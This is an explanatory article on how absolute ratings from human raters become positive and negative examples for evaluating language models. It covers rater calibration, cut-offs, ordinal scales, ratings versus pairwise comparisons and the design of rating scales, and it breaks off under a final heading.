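# Absolute rating scales for human preference data: reliability, rater calibration and the choice of cut-offs

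## How a numeric rating becomes a positive or negative example

An absolute rating is a score that a person gives to one item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, without having to choose between items. Developers of language models collect many such ratings by asking people how helpful, accurate or well written a model's response is. They often then use the scores to divide responses into positive examples, which a good automatic evaluator should accept, and negative examples, which it should reject. Whether a response counts as positive or negative can depend on who rated it and which cut-off was chosen.

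Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have researched errors in human scoring for decades, but AI developers rarely treat ratings as measurements that contain systematic error.

### Ratings and comparisons

The main alternative to a rating is a pairwise comparison, in which a rater looks at two items and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert gives an example of a rating in which a rater reads the response "Paris is the capital of France, known for the Eiffel Tower" and gives it 4 out of 5. To judge the same response by comparison, the rater would need a second response, say "Paris", and would report only which of the two is better. The 4 places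 the response on a scale by itself, whereas a comparison of two excellent responses can produce the same verdict as a comparison of two poor ones.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people from a graduate computer science course judge the same 720 conversations in two tasks. Each conversation had two possible responses from a language model. In one task, the raters scored every response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose response A, response B or neither, and rated the size of the difference from 0 to 2.

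A rating is absolute only if it scores a single response, so a number on the form does not make a judgment absolute. Researchers use "Likert scale" for almost any set of ordered answers, so the term alone does not identify an absolute rating. Lambert applies it to graded comparisons, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while other researchers apply it to scores for single responses.

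Some uses leave little choice but to collect ratings rather than comparisons. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well language models grade students' mathematics, describes comparison as central to collecting preferences, and single-item scoring as particularly important when the goal is a calibrated absolute judgment, as in grading against a rubric. Knowing that one student's proof is better than another's does little to establish whether it deserves half marks.

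### From scores to an evaluation set

To turn ratings into a test, developers usually have several raters score each response and then combine the scores, most simply by averaging them. They then choose a cut-off, the score that separates positive from negative examples. Finally, they run an automatic evaluator on the resulting evaluation set and count how often its verdicts match the labels.

The evaluator may be a reward model, which is a model that learns to predict how good people would find a response and outputs a single number. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, developers typically train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The training fits the scores *r* so that the probability of response 1 beating response 2 is

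p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves p unchanged. A score of 3 from such a model therefore doesn't by itself mean "good" or "bad". To interpret it that way, a developer needs examples that people have already sorted into good and bad.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs in place of a human rater. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In a companion prompt, the judge is given two responses and must choose the better one. People check both the scores and the comparisons from LLM judges against human data.

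Some evaluation sets don't start from numeric ratings. RewardBench 2, built by Malik and colleagues, contains 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model earns a point when it gives the correct response the highest score, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) used 100 good and 100 bad responses that experts picked by hand. A reward model with a range of 1 to 9 generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below.

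When labels come from ratings, developers also have to choose which ratings to keep and whether to cut them into classes. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, used up to five raters per response and kept only the three who agreed most. It then dropped the responses on which those three still differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, about 10% of the total. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) kept the numbers instead of cutting them into classes. Ten raters scored each sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity, from 1 to 7, and the combined scores were treated as the correct answers when testing LLM judges. The researchers still needed a cut-off to show some judges examples from the top of the scale. No sentence averaged 7, so they counted any average of 6.7 or higher as a 7.

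In *SummEval* (2020), five crowd workers and three experts scored each machine-written summary of a news article from 1 to 5 on relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency. Consistency means that the facts in the summary match the article. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers of text, turned the consistency scores into yes-or-no labels by counting a summary as consistent only if all the experts gave it a 5. A summary with expert scores of 5, 5 and 4 therefore gets the same negative label as one with three 1s. SummaC, another benchmark, also combines SummEval with five other datasets into a single yes-or-no task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tests LLM judges on SummaC, so it measures their accuracy against labels that no longer show the original scores.

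### Three raters and six responses

In this invented example, three raters, Ann, Ben and Cy, each score the same six responses from 1 to 7.

| Response | Ann | Ben | Cy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.00 |
| R2 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5.33 |
| R3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.33 |
| R4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4.33 |
| R5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.33 |
| R6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Rater's average | 5.83 | 3.17 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
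| Positives at "5 or more" | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The raters nearly agree on the order of the six responses. Among the fifteen possible pairs, the only reversal is that Ann scores R2 above R3 and Cy scores R3 above R2. On the other pairs, they differ only where one rater gives a tie and another doesn't. Yet with a cut-off of "5 or more", Ann's scores yield five positive examples, Ben's one and Cy's three. An LLM judge that accepted R1, R2 and R3 and rejected the rest would match all six of Cy's labels, but only four of Ann's and four of Ben's.

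A simple model, standard in the study of measurement, takes each rating apart:

rating = overall average + item quality + rater's shift + leftover error

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write a rating as x = μ + r + c + v, where μ is the average over all items, r is how far the item's true score lies from that average, c is the rater's systematic bias and v is noise. The bias c is negative for a severe rater, who tends to score the same items lower than others do, and positive for a lenient one.

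In the table, the overall average is 4.5. Ann's average is 1.33 above it, Ben's is 1.33 below and Cy's is equal to it, so their shifts are +1.33, −1.33 and 0. R4 averages 4.33, which is 0.17 below the overall average. The model breaks Ann's score of 6 on R4 into 4.5 − 0.17 + 1.33, or 5.67 using unrounded values, plus a leftover error of 0.33. The leftover error is at most 0.67 of a point for any of the eighteen ratings, so in this example severity and leniency distort the scores far more than chance does.

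The leftover error includes both slips of attention and tastes specific to one response. Cy may like the style of R3, for example. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*, which uses the same additive model, explains that the model omits such tastes because they cannot be estimated separately when each rater scores each item only once.

### Three separate problems

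The model helps to keep apart three difficulties that look alike from the outside, since each of them ends with a doubtful label.

The reliability of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between items rather than error. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, two raters who scored the same response from 1 to 5 gave the same number 35.7% of the time. They differed by one point 36.3% of the time, by two points 18%, and by three or four points nearly 10%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the disagreement came from chance, because a severe rater and a lenient one also give different numbers, however carefully they work.

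Raters are uncalibrated when they use the same number to mean different things. Ann and Ben are consistent, because their scores rise and fall together, but they lack absolute agreement, because they give different numbers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found this pattern in data OpenAI had collected on 639 summaries, which 15 trained raters scored from 1 to 7. Most raters were near the middle, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Raters also differed in how much of the scale they used. Rater 10, for example, tended to stay near the centre. The additive model is a simplification because a single shift up or down cannot describe this habit.

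Severity matters most when different people score different items, and many of those 639 summaries had scores from only one rater. Suppose Ann had scored only R5 and Ben only R2. R5 would get a 5 and become a positive example, and R2 would get a 4 and become a negative one, although all three raters rated R2 well above R5. The same problem can affect comparisons between AI systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that two models of identical quality can receive different ratings simply because one rater is harsher.

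The cut-off remains a problem even with reliable ratings and calibrated raters. Using the averages in the last column of the table, to which all three raters contributed equally, a cut-off of 4 makes four of the responses positive, a cut-off of 5 makes three, and a cut-off of 6 makes one. Neither the ratings nor the additive model determines the point at which a response becomes good. That depends on what "good" is to mean for the purpose at hand, and a cut-off chosen without regard to this is arbitrary.

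The cut also discards information. In the table, Ann's 7 for R1 and her 5 for R5 get the same label. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each pass-or-fail verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score with one cut-off. Doubling every score's distance from the cut-off changes no verdict. With a cut-off of 5, for example, a 4 becomes a 3 and a 6 becomes a 7. Cole constructed 14 such stretches from an LLM judge's scores on mathematics and science problems. None could be detected from the pass-or-fail verdicts, but all 14 could once the judge's scores had three grades.

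The additive model cannot detect an error that every rater makes about the same response, because the error goes into the estimate of the response's quality and the raters appear to agree perfectly. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) give evidence in *Averaging Bias* that this happens. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful to its source only if every sentence in it is, but people seem to accept summaries that are mostly right. The researchers looked for summaries that humans had labelled "faithful" although five LLM judges had all flagged the same sentence as unsupported. A person checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences and found that 61 were real errors. An automatic evaluator that is lenient in the same way will do well on the evaluation set, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high match with such labels measures similarity to human behaviour rather than adherence to the definition.

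### Ordinal and interval scales

All the averages so far have assumed that ratings form an interval scale, where equal steps stand for equal amounts. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale because the difference between 10 and 11 is the same as the difference between 30 and 31. Ratings from 1 to 7 may be only ordinal, which means that a 6 is better than a 5 by an unknown amount. For example, a rater might move from 1 to 2 as soon as a response contains one usable sentence, and reserve 7 for responses that could hardly be better. The step from 6 to 7 would then represent a much larger difference in quality than the step from 1 to 2.

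R2 and R3 both average 5.33. Ben gave each a 4, while Ann rated R2 one point higher than R3 (7 against 6) and Cy rated it one point lower (5 against 6). R2 is the better response if the step from 6 to 7 is larger than the step from 5 to 6, and R3 is better if it is smaller. If the top step counts double, so that a 7 is worth 8, R2's average rises to 5.67. A cut-off of 5.5 then accepts R2 and rejects R3, whereas with equal steps it rejects both.

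*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues that nobody can verify whether a rater perceives the steps on a scale as equal, and that averaging ratings can reverse the true preference between two systems. It also cites a 2019 count of 38 papers that used Likert scales, of which 31 treated the numbers as an interval scale and one gave a reason for doing so. In research on human-computer interaction, *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) reports wide agreement that a single question with ordered answers, such as a lone 1-to-7 score for "quality", should not be analyzed with statistics made for interval data. Averages over several related questions are more common and more disputed.

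Some statistical models estimate the steps between neighbouring points of a scale instead of assuming them. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses one from the Rasch tradition in psychometrics, with terms for the item, the rater's severity and each step. The paper applies it to nine language models that rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. The steps were in the right order for some questions, but mostly not for those on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The points on those scales therefore did not work as successive grades, even though the language models agreed closely with one another on violence. The human ratings of the same comments also had problems, and the makers of the dataset had reduced the five answers on genocide to two.

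A developer who applies a cut-off to one rater's scores needs only their order to be right, but one who averages several raters' scores first also needs the steps between scores to be at least nearly equal. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) tested models on dialogue summaries that three raters had scored from 1 to 5, both by correlation with the average score and after converting the scores to yes or no. The paper objects that the difference between one score and the next is hard to interpret, and proposes asking from the start whether a summary contains an inconsistency.

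## Deciding whether to rate responses or compare them

Ann, Ben and Cy gave six responses very different ratings but nearly agreed on their order. If they had compared the responses in pairs, their different uses of the rating scale wouldn't have mattered, but the comparisons wouldn't have shown whether any of the responses was good.

### What each format can show

The additive model makes this trade exact. Suppose Ben compares R1 with R4. With μ for the overall average, r for a response's quality and c for Ben's shift, and leaving the leftover error aside, the difference between Ben's two impressions is

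(μ + r₁ + c) − (μ + r₄ + c) = r₁ − r₄.

Ben's severity lowers his scores for both responses equally, so it cancels when he compares them, and he prefers R1, as Ann does. But the overall average cancels too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the responses are good.

Sorting responses into positive and negative examples, or comparing responses to different prompts, requires knowing how good each response is. A comparison shows only which of two responses is better. Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether a poem that won its comparison is better than tax advice that lost. Ratings can show this, but only if raters are calibrated and hold poems and tax advice to the same standard.

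The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of responses. Rating six responses takes six judgments, but comparing every pair takes 15. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n responses, or 1,225 for 50 responses. Researchers therefore often collect comparisons for only some pairs and fit a model that gives each response a score. One option is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to train reward models. Another is Elo, a chess rating system that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each game, by more when the result is surprising.

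### Whether raters agree more when they compare

In a fair test of the two formats, the same raters judge the same items in both. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* with 15 specialists in Chinese painting and 150 paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists worked on each category. They first scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, for a total of 3,750 scores. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs on the same five dimensions, with ties allowed. Each specialist judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, for a total of 45,900 verdicts.

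The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the items identically and close to 0 when their rankings have nothing in common. To compute W, rank the n items separately for each of the m raters and add up the ranks of each item. If the raters agree, some items collect good ranks from everyone and others collect bad ones, so the totals lie far apart. If the raters disagree, the totals bunch together. With S as the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average,

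W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

In the table of six responses, the best response gets rank 1 and tied responses share the average of their ranks. The rank totals are 4 for R1, 7 for R2, 7.5 for R3, 11.5 for R4, 15.5 for R5 and 17.5 for R6. Their average is 10.5 and S is 138.5. The largest possible S is 157.5, which the usual correction for ties lowers to 150, so W is 138.5/150, or 0.92. W depends only on the order of each rater's scores, so it is high even though Ann's scores are on average 2.67 points above Ben's.

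For the paintings, W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. With five raters, these values correspond to an average rank correlation between pairs of experts of about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension.

Differences in severity can't explain this gap, because each expert scored all 50 paintings in a category and W ignores the level of the scores. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though each expert could look at sample paintings for every score while rating. The coarse scale is a likelier cause, since five points force many ties among 50 paintings. Some experts used even fewer points in practice, with the share of 1s and 5s ranging from 10% to 81%. The gap also depends on the measure. Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of paintings two raters put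 in the same order, averaged 0.552 for comparisons and 0.532 for ratings.

The number of judgments is another likely cause. Each expert scored a painting once per dimension but compared it with others about 24 times, so occasional slips could average out in the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues conclude from control analyses that the advantage is intrinsic to comparing. In one analysis, they converted each expert's scores into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly, but on only 28.7% when the verdicts came from scores. This is good evidence that directly comparing two paintings is more dependable than taking the difference between two separate scores. But it doesn't equalize the number of judgments, because the 612 converted verdicts came from only 50 scores. Another control left out some experts but kept all the comparisons made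 by the rest. None of the controls reduced the number of comparisons to match the number of scores, so we don't know how much of the gap in W would remain if the numbers were equal.

The 15 experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating, or roughly seven hours and half an hour per expert. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. For ratings, three experts together reached 0.910 with the full panel and took about an hour and a half in total. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, because three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does. Even so, a team with a fixed budget might do better to hire more people and have them rate rather than compare.

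The organizers of the main annual machine translation evaluation have changed formats several times, according to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025). They moved from five-point scales to rankings in 2007 to improve agreement, used scores from 0 to 100 in 2016, and introduced a method in 2021 in which experts mark individual errors.

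Song and colleagues tested whether seeing two translations together improves on marking errors in one at a time. For each text, the same three professional translators used three methods: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two on a five-point scale that included a tie. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far the translators agreed on which translation was better. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

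| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Comparing translations without marking errors raised agreement only slightly. The only large gain came when translators working into German saw two versions together and also marked the errors. The study collected no overall numeric scores, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings. The translators had marked errors in single translations in 2023, a year before the other two tasks, so the timing differed as well as the format.

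The choice of method hardly mattered for ranking translation systems. All three methods favoured the same system in nine of ten pairs, and the dissenting result in the tenth was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors. Comparison was cheap here, though expensive for the paintings, because marking errors is slow and the translators compared each system with only one or two others.

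### Anchoring a ranking with a few ratings

Comparisons placed the paintings in order on a scale, but its units had no meaning outside the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to give them one. For each combination of category and dimension, they looked for two paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, choosing those whose expert ratings differed least. This gave them three to six anchors, depending on how many suitable paintings there were. They avoided 1 and 5 because scores at the ends of a scale can distort the fit.

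They then ran Elo through all the comparisons 150 times. After each pass, they moved every anchor 15% of the way back towards the value its rating implied, while the comparisons continued to determine where the other paintings stood in relation to the anchors. Finally, they converted each painting's Elo value q into a score with an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b))),

and chose a and b so that the anchors' scores came out close to their ratings. The curve keeps every score between 1 and 5.

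To check the result, the researchers repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' scores for a painting differed by an average of 0.157 of a point with anchors and 0.282 without them. Either way, the two methods put the paintings in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.99, so the ratings were needed to set the level of the scores but not the order.

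A few ratings on which experts agree closely can thus turn a ranking into scores, to which a developer could apply a cut-off. Both methods used the same anchors, so the close match between them does not prove the scores right. If all five experts rated an anchor too leniently, the scores from both methods would reflect that error.

### When the two formats conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, reported that ratings and direct comparisons often disagree about which of two responses is better. They had crowd workers score 1,000 responses from a small language model from 1 to 7, and had other crowd workers compare the same responses in 500 pairs. To compare the two methods, they counted the response with the higher score in each pair as the winner and equal scores as a tie.

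The paper's introduction puts the rate of conflict at 58% for people, but its tables show that this figure belongs to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model that did the same tasks. For people it was 59.4%. Their verdicts break down as follows, in percent of all pairs:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First scored higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
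| Second scored higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Most disagreements between ratings and comparisons involve ties. In 45.0% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two gave opposite winners in only 14.2%. When both gave a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

Some of the remaining conflict must come from the raters, since different people worked in each format. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth rater's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving a full point for the same verdict and half a point when only one side called a tie. The match was 62.7%. By the same scoring, the ratings and comparisons in the table above match at 63.1%. Changing both the format and the people produced about as much disagreement as changing the person within one format. The format may still have had some effect, because each side of the table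 pools three raters and should be steadier than one person's verdict.

In a further test, raters saw two responses together and scored both from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, the winner by these scores conflicted with the winner by scores collected separately for each response. Both sets of scores used the same scale, so the conflict can't come from the difference between scoring responses and choosing between them. Either people judge a response differently when they see another next to it, or the ratings were noisy.

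Ratings and comparisons agree much more closely when the same people give both in one sitting. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) published comparisons that raters had made alongside the scores in HelpSteer2. The raters saw a prompt with two responses, scored each response on a five-point scale, and then chose one of six verdicts from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. The correlation between the verdicts and the differences in helpfulness scores was 0.90. It would probably have been lower with separate raters, because people who have just scored one response above another have a reason to prefer that response in the comparison. The researchers had also removed the 10% of tasks on which raters disagreed most in their comparisons.

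Even in these favourable conditions, comparisons added information, because raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, some tied responses may also have differed slightly in ways that a whole-number scale can't record.

Comparisons can also introduce a preference for one position on the screen, an error that single ratings avoid. All 15 painting experts chose the painting labelled A in more than half of their comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, but the second responses also had somewhat higher helpfulness scores, so they may have been better. Showing each pair in a random order prevents this preference from favouring one system.

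The format can even affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. When people compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, too close to favour either reward model.

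### Small and large improvements

A comparison records which response won but not how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, while Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. Model B therefore wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each improvement in spelling and style is worth 0.2, Model A is better by 100 to 0.4.

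No method that relies only on comparisons of responses to the same prompt can always select the model that a developer prefers. Suppose that two models differ on only two prompts, and that the first model is better on prompt 1 and the second on prompt 2. Two developers agree on the better response to every prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. Both developers would give the same verdict in every comparison, so their data would be identical, however much they collected. The method would therefore select the same model for both, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

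Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the argument does not depend on noise or small samples. It does assume that each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. If the developers compared the two models as a whole, or said which of two improvements mattered more, their answers would differ and the problem would disappear. The data lack information about importance, and numeric scores are only one way to collect it.

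The Bradley–Terry model infers the importance of a difference between two responses from the share of raters who prefer one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that this share measures how obvious the difference is. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, but the second difference matters far more.

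The theorem does not support using ordinary rating scales. Whitfill and Slocum reject them because 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as 1 out of 5. They instead asked five raters for the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better of two responses, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. In a variant of the task, raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

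The preferred model stays the same if someone adds a constant to all the scores for one prompt, or multiplies every score by the same positive number. Ratios between scores therefore don't need to mean anything, but a difference of one point must be worth the same on every prompt. This is a strict form of the interval assumption, and a 1-to-7 scale could not meet it in the medical example. Avoiding the error is worth 500 times as much as one of the small improvements, but the largest possible difference on the scale, six points, is only six times the smallest.

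In practice, comparisons selected the right model more often than the theorem might suggest. In 401 cases where two models differed on three prompts, raters also said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts raters would pay favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of cases, against 83.3% for training on comparisons. In a full training run, the two methods gave the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Weighting each case by the amount a rater would pay changed these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%, so the amounts helped mostly in cases where raters would pay more. The amounts were also noisy, since agreement between raters on a small shared set was only about 67%.

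### An option to reject every response

A simpler addition to a comparison is an option such as "none of these is acceptable". Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show how this gives a reward model a meaningful zero. They set the score of the rejection option to 0, so that with two responses the probability of choosing response 1 is

p = exp(R₁) / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where the 1 stands for rejecting both. The score R₁ is then the logarithm of how many times more often people choose response 1 than reject both. A positive score means that the response is acceptable.

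Suppose that 60% of raters choose response 1, 20% choose response 2 and 20% reject both. If a response's score is the natural log of its share divided by the share rejecting both, response 1 scores ln(60/20), or 1.10, and response 2 scores 0. For another prompt, 15% choose response 1, 5% choose response 2 and 80% reject both, so the scores are −1.67 and −2.77. Response 1 wins by three to one on both prompts, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which ignores rejections, would find the same difference of 1.10 each time and miss that most raters rejected both responses to the second prompt.

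The zero point can still represent different levels of quality. Rho and Lee let the standard for acceptance vary by prompt, since people may demand more of a factual answer than of a story, so a score of 0 means "just acceptable for this prompt". The zero point would also depend on the rater, because a severe rater such as Ben would reject more often than Ann. The option therefore brings back some of the calibration problem that comparisons avoid.

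Rho and Lee tested the idea only on simulated choices. A sentiment classifier scored computer-written film reviews from −1 to 1, with 0 as the cut-off for acceptability, and the researchers added random noise to imitate a rater's choices. When their reward model picked the best of 32 reviews for each of 1,000 prompts, it wrongly classified 210 unacceptable picks as acceptable, up from 104 when it had only one review per prompt, because more reviews gave it more chances to overrate a bad one. They then generated the reviews in two batches of 16 and required a score well above 0, which cut the errors to 63 and lowered average quality only from 0.486 to 0.466. The simulation used a fixed standard, so it shows that a model can learn such a standard but not that people apply one consistently.

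Real raters used a similar option in HelpSteer2-Preference, "Neither response is valid", but Wang and colleagues excluded these judgments from training.

### Choosing a format

For a reward model that only has to pick the better of two responses, either format can work. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, using ratings, comparisons or both for the same responses, and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Training on comparisons gave 91.5 when it used only the winner, and 92.7 when it also gave more weight to strong preferences. Training first on ratings and then on comparisons gave 93.7. These differences are small, and using the strength of preferences seems to matter at least as much as the choice of format. In early experiments, the researchers had less success with comparisons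 derived from ratings.

The main advantage of training on ratings is that the model's scores have a fixed meaning. RewardBench can't measure this because it tests only whether a model scores the better response higher. The model trained on ratings usually gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The best model, whose training ended with comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and no point on that range marks a good response. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend models trained on ratings for filtering training data, where a developer may want to discard everything below a fixed standard.

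Comparisons suit projects that need to rank a few systems on the same prompts, especially when the differences are small. They are also suitable when nobody can check how raters use a scale. Ratings suit projects that need positive and negative examples, have to judge responses to many different prompts together, or have too many responses to compare. If the only question is whether any response to a prompt is acceptable, comparisons with a rejection option may be enough, though a yes-or-no rating of each response would answer it more directly.

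If the budget covers both, raters can score every response first and then compare pairs with equal or nearly equal scores, where a comparison adds the most information. The scores that raters agree on most can serve as anchors. In the invented example, R2 and R3 both average 5.33. A direct comparison could show which is better, but whether the better one should be a positive example would still depend on what the raters understand by a 5 or a 6.

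## Designing the scale and the instructions

Two raters will mean the same thing by a 5 only if someone has told them what it stands for. The designer of a rating task settles this by choosing the quality to score, the number and wording of the points, and how responses appear on the screen. Poor choices often show in the distribution of scores, so it's worth collecting a small trial batch and plotting each rater's scores before the main collection.

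### Choosing the quality to score

A single score for overall quality is quick to collect and can reflect faults that the designer didn't think to list. But raters must decide how much each aspect counts. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what matters in a language model's behaviour. On a scale of importance from 0 to 100, factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with people's values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Two people could therefore notice the same strengths and faults in a response and still give it different overall scores.

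Even a narrower quality can combine several things. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six LLM judges to score the truthfulness of answers from 0 to 5, considering accuracy, completeness and the avoidance of common misconceptions. For one answer, which attributed a quotation to the novelist Michael Cunningham, the LLM judges' scores averaged 0 and the students' averaged 3.07. The students may all have thought the answer partly right, or some may have believed the attribution while others didn't. Their individual scores would distinguish these possibilities, because a split would produce one cluster near the bottom of the scale and another near the top.

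Scoring each quality separately avoids some of this confusion but takes longer. The separate scores are also of little use if raters form one general impression and repeat it. This shows up as scores for two qualities that almost always match, even when a response is, for example, fluent but wrong.

Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted to study how people's opinions differ. A developer who wants to label responses as helpful or unhelpful needs raters to apply the same definition, so has to supply one.

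### The number of points

Raters have to give the same score to responses they can tell apart if the scale has too few points, and they have to choose between scores that mean the same thing to them if it has too many.

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students, rate five aspects of service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same questions on ten scales, with 2 to 11 points, and also by writing a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The table gives some of the results. "Match with overall rating" is the correlation between a person's scores for the five aspects and a separate overall rating of the shop or restaurant. The last two columns show how respondents rated each scale, out of 100.

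| Points | Correlation between first and second rating | Match with overall rating | Quick to use | Let me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman recommend scales with 7, 9 or 10 points. However, the differences above five points are small, and the number of points made no statistically significant difference to how well scores matched the overall rating.

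The study's correlation shows whether each person gave similar scores twice. It doesn't measure agreement between raters, because people rated different shops and restaurants. Someone as lenient as Ann would be lenient both times, which would raise the correlation. The older studies that Preston and Colman review are closer to the problem of labelling responses. In one, agreement between raters was about the same with three, five, seven and nine points, and fell with eleven. In a computer simulation, agreement rose as the scale grew to seven points and hardly changed from there to 100.

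Longer scales don't always produce finer distinctions. *The Effect of Decreasing Response Options on Students' Evaluation of Instruction* (2008) compared two versions of a form on which 5,616 students rated the teaching they received. On average, students used 32% of the range of a 5-point scale and 19% of a 10-point scale, less than two points in either case. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores clustered at multiples of ten are the usual sign that raters aren't using the extra precision.

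A cut-off doesn't carry over neatly from one scale to another. Preston and Colman converted their scores to a common range with the formula

(rating − 1) / (number of points − 1) × 100.

When scores are rescaled to 0–100, a 5 on a 7-point scale becomes 66.7. On a 5-point scale, a 3 becomes 50 and a 4 becomes 75, so no score on that scale corresponds to the cut-off of "5 or more" that divided Ann's, Ben's and Cy's ratings.

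People may also answer differently when the number of scale points changes. For *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, Dawes (2008) had interviewers ask three groups of 300, 250 and 185 people the same eight questions by telephone, using a 5-point, 7-point or 10-point scale. When the scores were converted to a score out of ten, the two shorter scales had the same average, and the 10-point scale's average was 0.3 lower. The spread and shape of the scores hardly differed. A shift of 0.3 would rarely matter in a customer survey, but it could change the labels of many responses close to a cut-off.

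### The same items on three numeric ranges

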